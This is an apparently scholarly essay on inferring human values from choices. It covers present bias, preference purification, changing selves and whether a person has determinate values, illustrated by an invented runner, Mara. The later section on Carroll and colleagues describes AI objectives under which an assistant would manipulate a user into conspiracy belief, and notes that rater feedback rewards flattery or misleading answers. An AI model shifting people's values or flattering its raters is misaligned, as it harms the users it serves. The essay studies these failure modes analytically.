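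The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour much as the program does. They can't show that either the people or the program is right about Alice, because she is invented. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* describes a follow-up that added other kinds of planner to the program, including greedy and short-sighted ones.

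### Why choices do not reveal patience

The value of 0.5 for Mara's β was an assumption, and her choices can't confirm it. Suppose an observer somehow knows that a run is worth exactly +0.6 to her in the evening and −1.4 in the morning. If C is the cost of the run and B is the later benefit, then

β(B − C) = 0.6 and −C + βB = −1.4.

These are two equations with three unknowns, so they have many solutions:

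| β | Cost of the run | Later benefit | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 5.50 | +3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 5.20 | +1.20 |
| 0.8 | 10.00 | 10.75 | +0.75 |

All three versions of Mara behave identically. Because the last column is always positive, an assistant that accepted the present-bias account could decide to wake her without knowing β. But it would need to know β if the run clashed with something else she wanted, such as a breakfast with a friend that was worth 2 to her.

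Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed how much choices leave undetermined in economists' standard model, which uses exponential discounting. An observer has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the influences that only the chooser knows about, and the present and future values of one reference option. Given these, exactly one set of values for the other options fits the data. If the observer supplies different ones, a different set of values fits the same data perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar cite an extreme case from the economist Charles Manski, in which a discount factor of zero always fits. With that discount factor, Mara gives later benefits no weight, and the whole value of running to her is −1.4.

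According to Abbring (2020), researchers usually respond by choosing a discount factor in advance. They could instead assume that something changes an action's future consequences but not its present ones, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. The treat that arrives a week after the run could meet this condition if Mara gets no pleasure from looking forward to it. An observer could then work out β by comparing its effect with that of an immediate treat, as long as the treat would be equally welcome on either day. Abbring found that exclusion restrictions don't in general identify a single discount factor, although economists commonly believe they do.

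Even knowing exactly how somebody discounts would not be enough to infer their values. Suppose the observer knows that β = 0.5 but sees only the choices Mara makes in the morning. A run with an immediate burden of 4 and a later benefit of 5.2 is worth −1.4 to her then, the same as a run with a burden of 2 and a benefit of 1.2. Without discounting, the first is worth +1.2 and the second −0.8, so an assistant that wanted to correct for present bias would wake her for the first run and let her sleep instead of going on the second.

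Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. Suppose a person discounts in one way and an observer wants to know the best policy under another, such as exponential discounting. Even with unlimited data, some reward functions fit the person's behaviour equally well but lead to different best policies. One of their theorems holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated people in nearly every environment, provided that the two ways of discounting give the next step different weight relative to the present one.

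Mara's evenings don't settle the matter. A run worth −0.8 is worth −0.4 when she considers it in the evening, which alone gives her no reason to set an alarm. But if setting the alarm gives her a feeling of virtue worth 1, the total is +0.6, the same as before.

### The same question, asked differently

Choices can also conflict when the delay is the same. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to put a value on a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The usual explanation is that people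 feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. That explains the gap, but it doesn't establish whether the choosers undervalued the mug or the sellers overvalued it.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose soon after lunch. This was true even when the snacks were due at the same time of day. The wait was about a week either way, so discounting doesn't explain the difference.

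People's choices may often conflict from one occasion to the next. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

Armstrong's essay *One-step hypothetical preferences* treats this variation as information. It considers all the brief prompts that could make a person think about an issue in the course of a week, such as a friend's question or an item on television. The prompts have to be brief so that a machine using them has little chance to change the person's values. Different wordings may bring different pictures of the issue to mind and so lead to contradictory judgements. Armstrong expects more contradictions when the question is new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.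 But he doesn't expect the answers to be random, and he thinks the pattern of contradictions is itself relevant. A machine with all the answers would still have to decide which wording to act on.

### Removing a conflict by redescribing it

Splitting options more finely can remove any inconsistency, as Broome saw. Armstrong has pointed out that letting preferences depend on the time or some other circumstance can do the same. This is often sensible, since wanting food before lunch and not after it doesn't mean someone is confused. Mara's preferences are also consistent if she prefers running in the evening and sleeping in the morning.

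Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why including the time of choice in the description of an option doesn't help someone who has to choose for another person. Suppose that "a run that Mara chose in the evening" and "a run that Mara chose in the morning" are different options. An assistant that decides for her can't give her either one. It can only give her "a run that the assistant chose", which she has never accepted or refused, so her past choices provide no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel therefore leave the time of choice out of the description and treat it as an "ancillary condition", which may affect what a person chooses but not how good the options are for them. They acknowledge that analysts may disagree about which features of a situation to treat this way.

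### Keeping only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking options only where a person's choices don't conflict. Option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They proved that this relation has no cycles, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. They also proved that no relation can make finer distinctions without contradicting some of the person's choices.

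It ranks few of Mara's options. She chooses running over sleep in the evening and sleep over running in the morning, so it ranks neither above the other. The mornings without the lock are enough to give this result, because she ran on 4 of them and stayed in bed on 16. If she never gets up at six to sit in a cold kitchen, it ranks both running and sleeping above doing that.

The relation leaves many other options unranked for people with present bias. Suppose that β = 0.5, with no other discounting, and that someone can have a reward of 3 today or 8 in two days. If she could commit herself now, she would wait, because the 8 is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to her today. But if 4.5 is also available tomorrow, she foresees that she will take it then, since the 8 will still be worth only 4 to her. Today, tomorrow's 4.5 is worth only 2.25 to her, so she takes the 3. Because she chose 3 when 8 was available,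 the relation doesn't rank 8 above 3.

A theorem in the paper implies that the later reward would have to exceed 12, because the relation in effect applies β once for each day of waiting, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3. With a much milder bias of β = 0.95, a reward a year away would have to be more than 100 million times as large as today's to rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the relation may be useful for questions about short-term procrastination but not for questions about retirement.

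To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, some American visitors to Britain look left and step into traffic coming from the right, but we don't infer that they wanted to be hit. If Mara is too sleepy at six to remember why she set the alarm, an observer could discard her morning choices and rank running above sleep. If she knows what she is giving up, this test gives no reason to discard them. Some people would still trust her evening choice because the temptation is far away, while others would trust her morning choice because she feels what getting up is like only then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

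Mara's use of the lock doesn't resolve the conflict either. It is a choice between her evening choice and her morning choice, but she has to make it in the evening, again before she faces the cold and the effort. Bernheim and Rangel also doubt that an observer should just go by the more frequent choice, because the conditions in which a person chooses best may be rare.

### Purified preferences

Many economists want a more definite ranking and are willing to overrule some choices to get it. They treat the conflicts as the result of mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification", a phrase they take from Hausman. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who recommend nudging people towards better decisions, appeal to what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information,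 unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Purification can be a calculation, like the one Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for doctors whose patients have given inconsistent answers about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's biases, resets the biases to neutral, and works out what the patient would then choose. Doing the same for Mara means changing β from 0.5 to 1, which makes running worth +1.2. But this assumes that she has a bias to reset, and she doesn't if her tastes differ between evening and morning.

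Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists. They imagine Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it violates no principle of reasoning. So even perfect reasoning might not make his choices independent of the display. If he needed a fixed preference to be rational, he might have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that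 Joe had it all along.

Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues argue against treating the reflective system as the inner agent. They say it evolved later and may mainly help the automatic system with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

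They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies sell identical electricity, households often fail to choose the cheapest, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. Prices rank these options without relying on anyone's judgement, but nothing similar ranks cake against fruit, or running against sleep.

Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, because it also discards choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired. But it is more cautious, since it leaves options unranked if the remaining choices still conflict. Hausman replied to the criticism of purification, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

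*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result based on four assumptions about choice and welfare. Its review of the field finds that economists differ mainly in which of two assumptions they use to infer what is good for people from their choices. One is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context, and the other is consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to the person's own choices. It is hard to keep both assumptions for the students with the mugs, whose valuations depended on whether they were choosing or selling.

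*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, without assuming a flawless reasoner inside the person. This answers the complaint about psychology well. But Mara could make her attitudes coherent either by getting up when the alarm rings or by no longer setting it, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

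## Values that change during a life

Suppose five years later Mara no longer sets the alarm. Her choices no longer conflict, because she wants to sleep in both when she goes to bed and at six the next morning. An observer who knew only her recent behaviour would conclude that she doesn't want to run. An observer with the full record would also have to decide what happened to her earlier wish to run and whether it still counts.

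### What counts as a change

Mara could have stopped for several reasons. A doctor may have told her that running was ruining her knees, or she may have come to care less about fitness. She may always have preferred a quiet life and only now admitted it. Or her partner may have complained about the alarm until she gave in. Most people would say that her values changed only if she came to care less about fitness.

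In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) tries to separate real changes in values from apparent ones. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates loses interest when she learns that it is empty, but she likes chocolate as much as before. Someone who obeys a gunman hasn't changed their values either. To tell a real change from the development of a latent value, Ammann asks whether the person could have developed differently. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or may come to believe that a strong state prevents more violence than pacifism does. Because both were possible, either outcome is a real change. If only one had been possible, the child would merely have developed a value that they already had.

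An observer can test some of these explanations. If another doctor says that Mara's knees are fine and she starts running again, she probably stopped because of what she believed. The test for latent values is harder to apply, because a record covers only the life the person actually led. The test may also give odd results. If every teenager, however raised, comes to care what other teenagers think, it implies that six-year-olds already have this value.

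One can also redescribe almost any change in values as new information. If Garry learns to love poetry, he may have gained a value, or he may always have wanted pleasure and found a new source of it. Ammann objects that someone can always invent a deeper, fixed value to explain a change, and that knowing Garry wants pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will like jazz. This is a good objection to using the pleasure theory to predict what Garry will like. But an assistant that accepted the theory might replace his poems with anything he enjoyed more.

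Two people can make the same request when only one person's values have changed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God while looking at a Michelangelo sculpture, is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, and asks for a priest as she is dying. Pettigrew thinks that Brenda's values have changed and that Bill's have not, because terror is interfering with the usual link between his values and his actions. Anyone who identifies preferences with choices has to conclude that both people's preferences changed.

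*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), largely avoids the question. It defines a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available method of learning rewards would infer then. If that method doesn't distinguish hunger from taste, someone who refuses a second breakfast because they are full has a new reward function under this definition. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward, but think separating the two completely would be very hard and would itself require value judgements.

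### The present or the whole life

If Mara's values really have changed, the simplest rule is to go by what she wants now. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports a version of this rule with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but he expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him in middle age. Parfit considers this indefensible, because the young man would give what he finds contemptible the same weight as what he finds worthwhile. Parfit adds that if the young man expected to become wiser and knew what he would then believe, he would in effect believe it already.

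This argument is weaker for tastes that don't rest on a judgement about what is worthwhile. Pettigrew's example is Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If only his present tastes count, he should pay. One could reply that Erik also wants his older self to be happy. But then his later tastes count only because he happens to care about them now.

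The opposite rule gives equal weight to a person's desires whenever they have them, on the grounds that timing alone shouldn't matter. Parfit tests this rule on one of his own past desires. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He then lost the desire without coming to think that poetry mattered less. Equal weighting implies that he still has a strong reason to write poems, which most people would find hard to believe. But anyone who ignores Parfit's old desire because it is past has accepted that timing can matter, and needs a new argument for giving future desires the same weight as present ones. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases*, Sullivan thinks that people should care about their distant future selves as much as their present ones.

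Most people care when their pain occurs. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday and was in agony throughout, or he will have a painful one-hour operation later today. He would much rather have had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain more pain.

Parfit also distinguishes past desires that are conditional on lasting, such as wanting to swim this afternoon if one still feels like it, from those that aren't. For example, someone who meets a stranger on a train may want her to succeed in life while knowing that the wish will soon fade. If a person drops a desire because they no longer think its object worthwhile, they can usually ignore it, unless the change was a corruption. To apply these distinctions to Mara, an observer would need to know whether her wish to run was conditional on lasting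 and why it ended, and the record of her mornings doesn't show either.

### The Russian's promise

Sometimes a person foresees the change and tries to prevent it from having any effect. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

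Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. If a general orders an attack and tells his troops to disregard any later order, they should still retreat when he tells them to. We make an exception when the recipient isn't thinking clearly, as when a smoker who asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife can believe she is still bound only if she thinks that she made the promise to someone else, the young man she married, and that her husband is merely his later self. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural.

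An AI assistant could be in the wife's position. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant should refuse if she is like the smoker and obey if she is like the general. If she is like the Russian, it has to decide whether to serve the earlier Alice or the later one.

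### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew proposes a compromise, which is to treat a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is then a weighted average,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where each U is how much one self values the outcome and the weights α add up to 1. The present self's beliefs determine how likely each outcome is.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present, police work is worth 3 to her and conservation 5, because the police would give her little room to direct herself. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. If she joined the police she would come to value conformity more, and the work would then be worth 10 to her. Conservation would leave her values unchanged. If her present self has a weight of α, her future self has the rest, and her past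 doesn't count, she should join the police if

3α + 10(1 − α) > 5,

which means if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves with closer connections to the present one, such as shared memories or values. He thinks past selves may count too. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but also studied hard at school so that she would have another way to earn a living. She recently lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics, which she can do only because she studied hard. Pettigrew argues that she may reasonably give her past wishes some weight, just as a student might consider the wishes of her dead grandmother, who made sacrifices for her education. Two observers could therefore agree about what Aneri or Blandine wants at every moment of her life and still recommend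 different careers, because they weight her selves differently.

The weights also have no definite meaning until all the selves' values are on one scale. The evenings and mornings when Mara still set her alarm show why. Running was worth +0.6 to her in the evening and −1.4 in the morning. If the evening self has a weight of w, running wins when

0.6w − 1.4(1 − w) > 0,

which requires w to be above 0.70. But the +0.6 already includes her present bias, which halves everything that lies in the future. Without that factor, the evening value is +1.2 and the threshold falls to 0.54. An observer who gave the evening self a weight of 0.6 would let her sleep on the first measure and wake her on the second.

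Her behaviour reveals only the product of λ and Δ, so it can't determine the scale. If she chooses half as reliably when she is sleepy, her 4 runs in 20 mornings imply a Δ of about −2.8 instead of −1.4, and the threshold rises to 0.82.

For Mara, a common unit is enough, because she has both an evening self and a morning self whether or not she runs. Aneri's police-officer self exists only if she joins the police, so the zero point matters too. Suppose we subtract 6 from every value this self assigns. The differences between her options stay the same, but police work is now worth 4 to her instead of 10. Since 3α + 4(1 − α) is always less than 5, conservation ranks higher whatever the weights.

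One way to fix the unit and the zero is to give each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining more horrible tortures. His own method relies on comparisons the person makes. For example, Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by exactly as much as she once preferred one flavour of ice cream to another. Two suitable judgements of this kind would fix the scale. Asking her for them is reasonable, but the observer has to take her word for them, because no choice she faces compares how much she likes something now with how much she liked it then.

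Averaging values can also make the result depend on how finely we describe the options. Pettigrew gives the example of two friends, Maura and Noni, who can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and one about the city at −5, and is 75 per cent sure that it is about the president. Noni has the opposite tastes and the opposite expectation. Seeing *Washington* is therefore worth

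0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1

to each of them, and they should go. But if we list the two possible films separately, each has an average value of −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew admits that his rule for selves has the same problem, though he thinks he can answer it.

### Where a person ends in time

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* goes further than treating a person as a group. It argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person at two different times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the view with Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, for no particular reason, and never finishes her degree. The book holds that how someone was at other times has no special role in what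 rationality requires of them now, so Carrie need not have been irrational on any given day, even though her behavior over the years looks irrational. On this view, looking for one set of values behind all her choices would be like looking for one set behind the choices of three different students.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. This requirement would help an observer interpret someone who has decided to become a doctor and is now choosing courses. It would help less with Carrie, who keeps dropping the plan.

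Parfit holds that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees. He imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at the age of twenty. The man may have so little connection to his younger self that he no longer deserves punishment. If the connections weaken gradually, there is no natural point at which an observer should stop adding evidence to one record of a person's values and start another.

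The philosopher Mark Johnston describes a stranger version of this problem. If a person is made up of stages, any long enough run of those stages is also very like a person. Johnston calls these shorter-lived things personites. One of them began when Mara did and will end next Tuesday. It seems to have whatever gives a person moral status, yet if Mara trains all week for a race two weeks from Saturday, it does the training but ends before the race.

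Personites exist at different times, so they don't all make the same choices, unlike the candidates in the problem of the many. Suppose that, on mornings without the lock, Mara ran three times in four during her twenties and once in four during her thirties. With λ = 1, the personite that lasted through her twenties has a Δ of +1.10, and the one that lasted through her thirties has a Δ of −1.10. If both decades contribute the same number of mornings, the Δ for the two combined is 0, which doesn't match her choices in either decade.

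*Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* offers a reply to the moral problem. Suppose Mark learns Hungarian, and Shorty, one of his personites, ends before the language is of any use. Mark and Shorty are not distinct individuals in the relevant sense, because their stages belong to the same person. So even if Shorty has moral status, it doesn't follow that he has a right against Mark making him learn Hungarian. The case would be different for a tiny person who lived beside Mark's lung and suffered whenever Mark breathed heavily, because the two would share no stages. This is a plausible defence of Mark's right to make plans for himself. But an assistant that pushes Mark to learn Hungarian shares no stages with him or Shorty, so the defence doesn't obviously extend to the assistant.

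### Changes that are themselves suspect

The way a person's values changed sometimes gives us a reason to doubt the new values, the old ones or both. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. People choose these experiences without knowing what they are choosing, and later judge them by values that the experiences gave them.

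Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows how misleading the later judgement can be. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She would much prefer to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a poor reason for conceiving now.

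One might try to help people like Deborah by finding out how parenthood changed others. According to Pettigrew, Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic because it defers to other people's values. Pettigrew thinks such evidence can be good enough to act on. This disagreement is important for value learning because a machine could have records of millions of parents but none of Deborah as a parent.

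Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying such adapted preferences is a poor measure of how well people are doing. He also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like. But if she prefers the country again as soon as she has to move back, her preferences are just changing with her circumstances. If Mara lost interest in running after an injury and regained it once she healed, this test would count her loss of interest as an adaptation. The test can miss some adaptations, though, because resignation can outlast its cause.

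Other people set out to change their own values. Ammann describes Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone works towards appreciating a thing, such as fine cooking, before they can fully see what is good about it. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. An assistant that went only by Giang's current values would keep him away from Gail, while one that also considered his meta-preferences would encourage him to see her.

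### When the assistant causes the change

In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the world at each step is in some state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate things. An AI takes an action a, after which both states may change. The number R_θ(s, a, s′) measures how good a person in state θ considers the change from s to s′ under action a. Carroll and colleagues assume that all of this is known, including how each action affects θ, so nothing about the person is left to infer. Someone still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. The choice makes no difference if one policy is best according to every θ. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

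Their main example is Bob. An AI can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, in which case he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob values being shown the theories at −100, and the believer values it at +100. Suppose that both value being left alone at 0, that Bob starts as his ordinary self, and that there are three steps. If the AI shows him the theories every time and each step counts as Bob values it at that moment, the total is

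−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

Leaving him alone scores 0, so the AI does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others:

| Objective | Who evaluates each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Converts him (100 against 0) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him (300 against 0) | Ignores what he wanted before |
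| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone (0 against −300) | Can lock in his starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him to develop better values |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
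| Myopic reward | Bob as he is at that step, with later steps ignored | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Bob in one state that the designers consider correct | Depends on the state they choose | Requires the designers to judge his values |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |

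Several of these rules look safe only because Bob starts as his ordinary self. If he starts as a believer, an AI following the initial-reward rule would keep him one, and would convert him back if he recovered by chance. Relearning his values periodically might not help, since a believer would ask the AI to continue.

An AI can also have a reason to change someone when its objective ignores the change. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. If his AI assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate it, rating it −10 per step. Under the initial-reward rule, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because the rule evaluates every step by the values he had before he tried it. The natural-shifts rule can fail in the same way, since without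 the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The real-time rule doesn't favour converting Bob over one or two steps, so a short horizon protects him. But clickbait pleases people immediately and reduces their trust later, so only an AI with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, the real-time rule always favours changing the person over a long enough horizon if the changed person's average reward can be higher than any average achievable without the change.

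They argue that existing systems already resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time are close to the real-time rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final-reward rule when people rate answers after reading them. Rating answers this way gives a model an incentive to flatter or mislead its raters.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence if every version of the person would do at least as well as without the AI. The difficulty is that this includes versions who would exist only if the AI created them. Suppose the AI could teach Bob statistics. He would enjoy the lessons, but the believer he could become would hate them. The rule forbids the lessons even if Bob never becomes a believer. The rule also depends on what counts as the AI doing nothing. For someone who has relied on an assistant for ten years, switching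 it off would be a major intervention.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every case, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They also point out that our judgment of a case can change with the story even when the numbers stay the same. Suppose the AI gets Bob to try swimming in the sea, which he dreads (−100) but then comes to love (+100). Converting him now seems kind, and leaving him alone seems a waste. They suggest that a richer model could let people evaluate the change itself, so that Bob could welcome becoming a swimmer and object to becoming a believer. However, once he had changed, Bob might be just as glad to have become a believer as to have become a swimmer.

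## Whether there is a fact about what a person values

Carroll and colleagues could state what Bob values at every step because they invented him, but nobody can do that for a real person. In Mara's case, including the lock changed the estimate of how much she wants to run from −1.39 to +2.20, and assumptions about willpower and present bias changed it again. Perhaps one figure is right and the observer can't tell which, or perhaps there is no right figure.

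Steiner concluded that there is no unique set of values to find. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. To infer values from a human being, someone has to choose the surroundings, the boundary, the method, a way to handle conflicts and a way to extrapolate.
2. Different reasonable choices lead to different values.
3. No fact about the person makes one set of choices correct.
4. So no single set of values is the person's own.

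The boundary, the description of the options and the model of the planner all support the first two steps. But both steps could be true even if there is a right answer that is hard to find. For example, nobody can now discover how many birds flew over Mara's house on a given day last year, and any estimate would depend on assumptions about birds, but there was a number. The argument therefore depends on the third step.

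### Hard to find, or not there

A reader of Steiner's essay raised a similar objection. The reader accepted that any model that explains people by their goals simplifies them, so no version will match a real person exactly, but thought it mattered only whether some version comes close enough to predict the person well. In the reader's view, Steiner's list showed only that such a version would be hard to find. Steiner replied that his main target was the assumption that people have a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, against which we can measure a machine's mistakes. He agreed that he needed to state his claim more clearly.

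In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher Robert Williams distinguishes cases where a person doesn't know enough to tell what they ought to do from cases where what they ought to do is indeterminate, so there is no answer for them to discover. Wants can also be either unknown or indeterminate. If Mara has firmly decided to give up running but has told nobody, an observer can find out what she wants by asking her, but if she is torn, there may be no fact about what she wants.

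*Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, also by Williams, argues that a person choosing between their own conflicting values is choosing under indeterminacy. If so, the indeterminacy is a problem for Mara when the alarm rings, as well as for observers.

A machine can act against what a person wants even if there is no fact about what she wants overall. Another reader disagreed, arguing that without such a fact there would be no fact about whether a machine does what people want, and so no problem to solve. But some men are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Similarly, a machine that locked Mara in a cellar would be acting against her wants on any reasonable account of them. In *Reducing Goodhart*, the series of essays that opened with his claim, Steiner tries to describe a machine's failures this way, by comparing its model of a person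 with other reasonable models.

### What complete knowledge would settle

To defend the third step, Steiner has to show that the question would remain open even if we knew everything about Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns only her behaviour, and something in her brain might determine which of the accounts that fit her behaviour is correct.

Steiner meant his thermostat example to fill this gap. We can know every physical fact about a thermostat, and he thinks that once we do, it is a mistake to keep asking whether it really wants a warm house or a warm sensor. He thinks people are similar. A reader suggested that we know more about people, since evolution tells us a lot about what they probably want. Steiner answered that evolution tells us this only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that someone must have interpreted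 the behaviour of some of them to learn that.

The thermostat is a weak guide to people, though, because it contains so little that could favour one interpretation. A person has memories and plans, and can think about what she wants. Still, the philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar claim about people, which he called the indeterminacy of translation. Two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet disagree about what some sentences mean, and no further fact would decide between them. Davidson extended this to beliefs and desires but thought it harmless, like being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

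### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, accepts Quine's claim but thinks it has more serious consequences. He starts with pictures made of 900 dots in ten rows. The printing rule alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, which produces five black bars, and a program then adds random errors. Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, sending the rule and the exceptions is shorter, because the best code for the exceptions needs only about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, the exceptions need about 730 bits, which is still a saving. When half are wrong, there is no saving and nobody can see the bars.

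Dennett argues that a pattern in an array of dots is real if some description of the array that uses the pattern is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He argues that beliefs and desires are real in this sense because they let us predict, with little effort, what people will do. By contrast, he notes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology.

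Such a pattern would still exist even if we knew all the physics. Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. This rule predicts everything that happens on the grid. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of the squares. An observer who recognised the chess could guess White's next move in their head, while one who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. A description in terms of wants can therefore be objectively good even if a complete physical description leaves wants out.

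More than one description of a person's beliefs and desires can predict their behavior well. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what a woman called Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. Both do much better than chance and treat their mistakes as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown wins that bet, but Jones may have won others, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. If their wins show no pattern that either could use to improve their account, Dennett thinks no deeper fact determines which account describes Ella's real beliefs. He accepts that an account can be plainly wrong, as when its defender has to claim that Ella mistook bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

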